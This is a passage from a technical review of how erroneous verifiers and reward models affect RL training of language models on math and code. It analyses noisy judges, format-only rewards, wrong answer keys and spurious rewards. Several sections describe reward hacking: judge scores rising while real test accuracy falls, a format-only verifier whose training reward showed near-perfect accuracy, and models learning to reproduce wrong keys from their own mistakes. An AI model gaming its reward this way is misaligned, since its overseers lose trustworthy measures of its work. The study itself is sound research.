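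| Llama 3.1 8B | Grade-school math | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| AceMath 7B | Grade-school math | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Only the first has close to equal rates. RM-Mistral passes more than half of wrong programs. The models trained on its verdicts solved about 9% of the programming problems. At that rate, only one in eight of the programs RM-Mistral passes would be correct.

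The two math reward models allow a rough test of whether the measured rates predict the outcome of training. These are the GSM8K accuracies of models trained with Dr. GRPO and no correction:

| Source of verdicts | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 1 | 74.33% | 65.69% |
| AceMath 7B | 0.59 | 70.90% | 52.52% |
| Injected errors (FPR 20%, FNR 30%) | 0.50 | 65.92% | 52.99% |
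| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 0.46 | 72.61% | 63.98% |

The Llama reward model produced the best noisy run for both trained models. Yet under Dr. GRPO the average update is proportional to J, so that reward model's verdicts should have worked worst among the noisy runs and AceMath's best. The Llama reward model's errors also did less damage than injected errors at nearly the same rates, by 7 points when training Qwen and 11 when training Llama.

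Sampling error in the measured rates is too small to explain this, since about 750 answers of each kind determine J to within about 0.05. Chance differences between single runs may account for some of it. A more likely cause is the mismatch noted earlier between altered reference solutions and the model's own answers. A solution with one changed number is otherwise sound, so a reward model may accept it more often than an answer with a real mistake.

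### Language model judges

Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their MBPP experiments with a language model judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. They trained Qwen3 8B with two judges from the Qwen3 family and scored the trained models by running the tests.

| Source of rewards | Runs | Best reward | Final reward | Share of final clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
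| Unit tests | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 100% |
| 30B judge | 1 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 96% |
| 4B judge | 1 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 42% |

In the run with the 4B judge, test scores on validation problems peaked after about 40 steps and then declined, while the judge's scores on training problems kept rising. The earlier three-kind example showed the same pattern, with wrong answers that the verifier passes displacing correct ones. Such displacement may not be the whole explanation, because the two sets of scores come from different problems. Plesner and colleagues did not identify a specific trick that the model learned.

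The 4B judge was not especially bad by the usual measures. It recognized more than 90% of correct outcomes, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between about 0.72 and 0.85 during training. These figures imply a precision of roughly 56 to 81%, so most of its passes were right. Yet training with it led to a much worse final result than training with 40% whole-group flips, which kept about 80% of the gain from training with clean rewards.

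The 30B judge had higher precision, but Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on the outputs of the model it was training, and precision depends on how many of those outputs are correct. A judge with a 20% FPR and a 5% FNR has a precision of 98% when 90% of programs are correct and 83% when 50% are. The weaker judge's low precision could therefore be partly a result of the failed training, as well as a cause. There was also only one training run per judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

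*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) avoids the problem of different outputs by comparing each training judge with a stronger judge on the same held-out responses. The judges grade responses against a written list of criteria. The comparison measures agreement with the stronger judge, which can also be wrong. The study concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but does not examine which errors lead to which outcomes.

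### A verifier that checks only the format

Hou also trained OLMo-2 1B with a verifier that passed every well-formed response, whatever its answer. Format compliance reached 97%, but accuracy on the test questions rose only from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other. These increases are 30% and 16% of the gain from training with correct verdicts. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the same model had achieved 91% and 106% of that gain.

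This verifier's error rates can be calculated from Hou's figures for the untrained model. Of that model's responses, 18.3% were correct, 75.9% were well formed but wrong, and 5.8% were malformed. No correct response was malformed, so the FNR was zero, but the verifier passed 93% of wrong responses, which gives a J of 0.07.

In a large group with this mixture, a malformed response gets an advantage of −4.0, and every other response gets 0.25, whether its answer is right or wrong. GRPO therefore strongly discourages malformed responses but does not favor right answers over well-formed wrong ones. The training signal disappears as malformed responses do, because the remaining responses all get the same reward.

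Learning the format does not fully explain the accuracy gains. If the malformed responses vanished and the share of correct answers among the rest stayed the same, accuracy would reach only 19.4%. Some of the remaining gain may come from the model becoming less random. On Hou's validation questions, the untrained model was right 42% of the time when it always chose its most probable next token, but only 21% when it sampled at random. The test scores used random sampling, so training can raise them just by making the model's most probable tokens more likely.

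Hou at first also used the training reward for validation, so the format-only runs appeared to have nearly perfect accuracy at all 80 steps. Only a separate correctness check showed how little the model had learned.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

Rule-based math checkers tend instead to reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models both classified 87,000 (38.5%) as correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

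The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not the false negative rate. Xu and colleagues collected four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all. If nearly all the other answers passed and were correct, the false negative rate was about 10%.

The errors were more common when Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems. On average, about 20% of completions were correct answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected every completion for 50% of prompts, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. So for about 15% of prompts, the group contained a correct answer but produced no update.

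If a checker has an FNR of 30% and its errors are independent, it rejects all three correct completions in a group only 2.7% of the time, whereas a checker that cannot parse the form of the answer rejects all three every time. A group in which every completion fails provides no training signal. This wastes computation but does not push the model toward a wrong answer, which fits the slower learning that Xu and colleagues observed.

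Their remedy is a small language model that rechecks only rejected answers. It sped up training and raised pass rates by up to 10% on a set of problems whose answers are hard to check, and it also improved results on standard benchmarks. Rechecking rejected answers cannot remove false positives and may add some. This matters because the 4B judge in Plesner and colleagues' experiment was a poor source of rewards even though it also rejected few correct answers.

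### Why a wrong answer key is not a coin flip

An answer key is the reference answer against which the checker compares a completion. A wrong key acts like the wrong majority answer described earlier, failing every correct completion and passing every completion that repeats the key's mistake. These errors recur each time the prompt comes up, as they do with a faulty test suite. Faulty test suites are common. Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong program.

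When the answer key is wrong, the share of completions that match it, w, replaces the pass rate in the earlier formulas for clean advantages. Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time and gives the keyed wrong answer 20% of the time. The keyed answer gets an advantage of 2.0, and every other answer, including the correct one, gets −0.5. The FNR is 100%, the FPR is 40%, and J is −0.4.

The damage from a wrong key depends on how often the model gives the keyed answer. If it never does, every completion fails and the prompt produces no update. If each completion gives that answer with probability w = 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a match, compared with 97% at w = 0.2. A random typing error in a key may therefore do little harm on its own prompt, while a key that matches the model's most common mistake will often reinforce it.

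### Experiments with wrong keys

Zhu and Kang tested this kind of error directly in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with supposedly wrong answer keys that earlier researchers had made from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They inspected 20 of these keys and found that 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

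To clean the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem and removed any problem whose key matched one, using a symbolic check and then a language model judge. They found no judging errors in a final sample of 100. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They then trained the same Qwen model on these problems with GRPO for three passes, using groups of 16.

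| Training signal | Result |
|---|---|
| All keys wrong | 9.0 points below correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC |
| Reward for a boxed answer, right or wrong | 1.2 to 5.6 points better than all keys wrong, or about equal |
| Random integers as keys | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

The model earned 149% more reward on wrong answer keys than on correct ones because the wrong keys came from its own mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. It beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower.

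The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The small losses at low noise levels are weak evidence for this, because two of Hou's clean runs differed by 3.3 points.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples (62%) and corrected them, and a second person checked each correction. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. These models are far larger than those in the injected-flip experiments, so wrong answer keys can harm large models too. The forward correction again gave no consistent improvement.

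### The dispute over spurious rewards

The keys that Zhu and Kang cleaned came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards* (a different Shao from the lead author of *DeepSeekMath*). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards, including the random ones mentioned earlier. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by these amounts:

| Reward | Gain in points |
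|---|---|
| Correct keys | 29.1 |
| Most common of 64 answers from the untrained model as the key | 27.1 |
| Wrong keys only | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a pass | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer passes | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang attribute the small loss from wrong keys to correct keys mixed in with them. The loss was 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and 9 after Zhu and Kang removed the correct keys, so contamination may well explain part of why the original loss was small. But if Zhu and Kang's run with correct keys gained about as much as Shao and colleagues' did, the model trained entirely on wrong keys still achieved about two thirds of that gain. The format reward finished 10 points behind wrong keys in Shao and colleagues' study but level or ahead in Zhu and Kang's, so the quality of the keys cannot be the only difference between the studies.

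In both studies, this Qwen model improves on MATH-500 without correct rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior the model showed before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code, and the solutions with code were correct much more often than those without. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of solutions contained code. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

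Random rewards carry no information, so the average advantage of every completion is zero. Shao and colleagues show that clipping still creates a bias toward tokens the model already considers likely. Suppose clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall below the lower limit but can never exceed the upper one, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, so clipping can only resist decreases in its probability. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the runs no longer improved reliably, and the random seed determined whether performance rose or fell.

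Models with other habits respond differently. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never wrote code for these problems, and making it start with Python lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only when trained with correct keys. Even for the Qwen model, correct keys were clearly better than the other rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data was collected. The other rewards changed its accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes part of the Qwen gains to memorized answers that training makes easier to retrieve.

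### Which property of the errors does the damage

The experiments with real verifiers measure how much performance is lost with a particular judge or answer key, but not which property of the errors is responsible. Replacing a 30B judge with a 4B one changes the false positive and false negative rates, the kinds of mistakes the judge overlooks, and how errors cluster within a group. Correcting BIRD's answer keys changes how many are wrong and which ones. To isolate the cause, an experiment has to hold the number of errors fixed and change only their pattern.

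In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson and Huang (2026) found that flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same share by a rule common to all prompts destroyed it. They attribute the difference to the parameters that prompts share. At practical batch sizes, a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the rest comes from other prompts. Errors that point in unrelated directions therefore cancel across a large batch, even if each one repeats whenever its prompt returns, but errors that favor the same kind of response on every prompt add up.

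Wrong keys for thousands of different problems have little in common except that a completion must state a readable final answer to match one. If their other effects on training largely cancel, training on them should resemble training on a format reward, which may explain why Zhu and Kang found roughly that. Persistence alone may therefore matter less than whether the errors push the model in the same direction.

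Wilson and Huang's finding applies to individual updates, and small differences can accumulate over a long run. In their experiments with majority voting, the updates were close to those from correct labels at every checkpoint they examined, but training on correct labels still gave better final results. Gupta and Joshi cite a worse case, in which the accuracy of the model's completions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% under majority voting while its reward rose. In another study they cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
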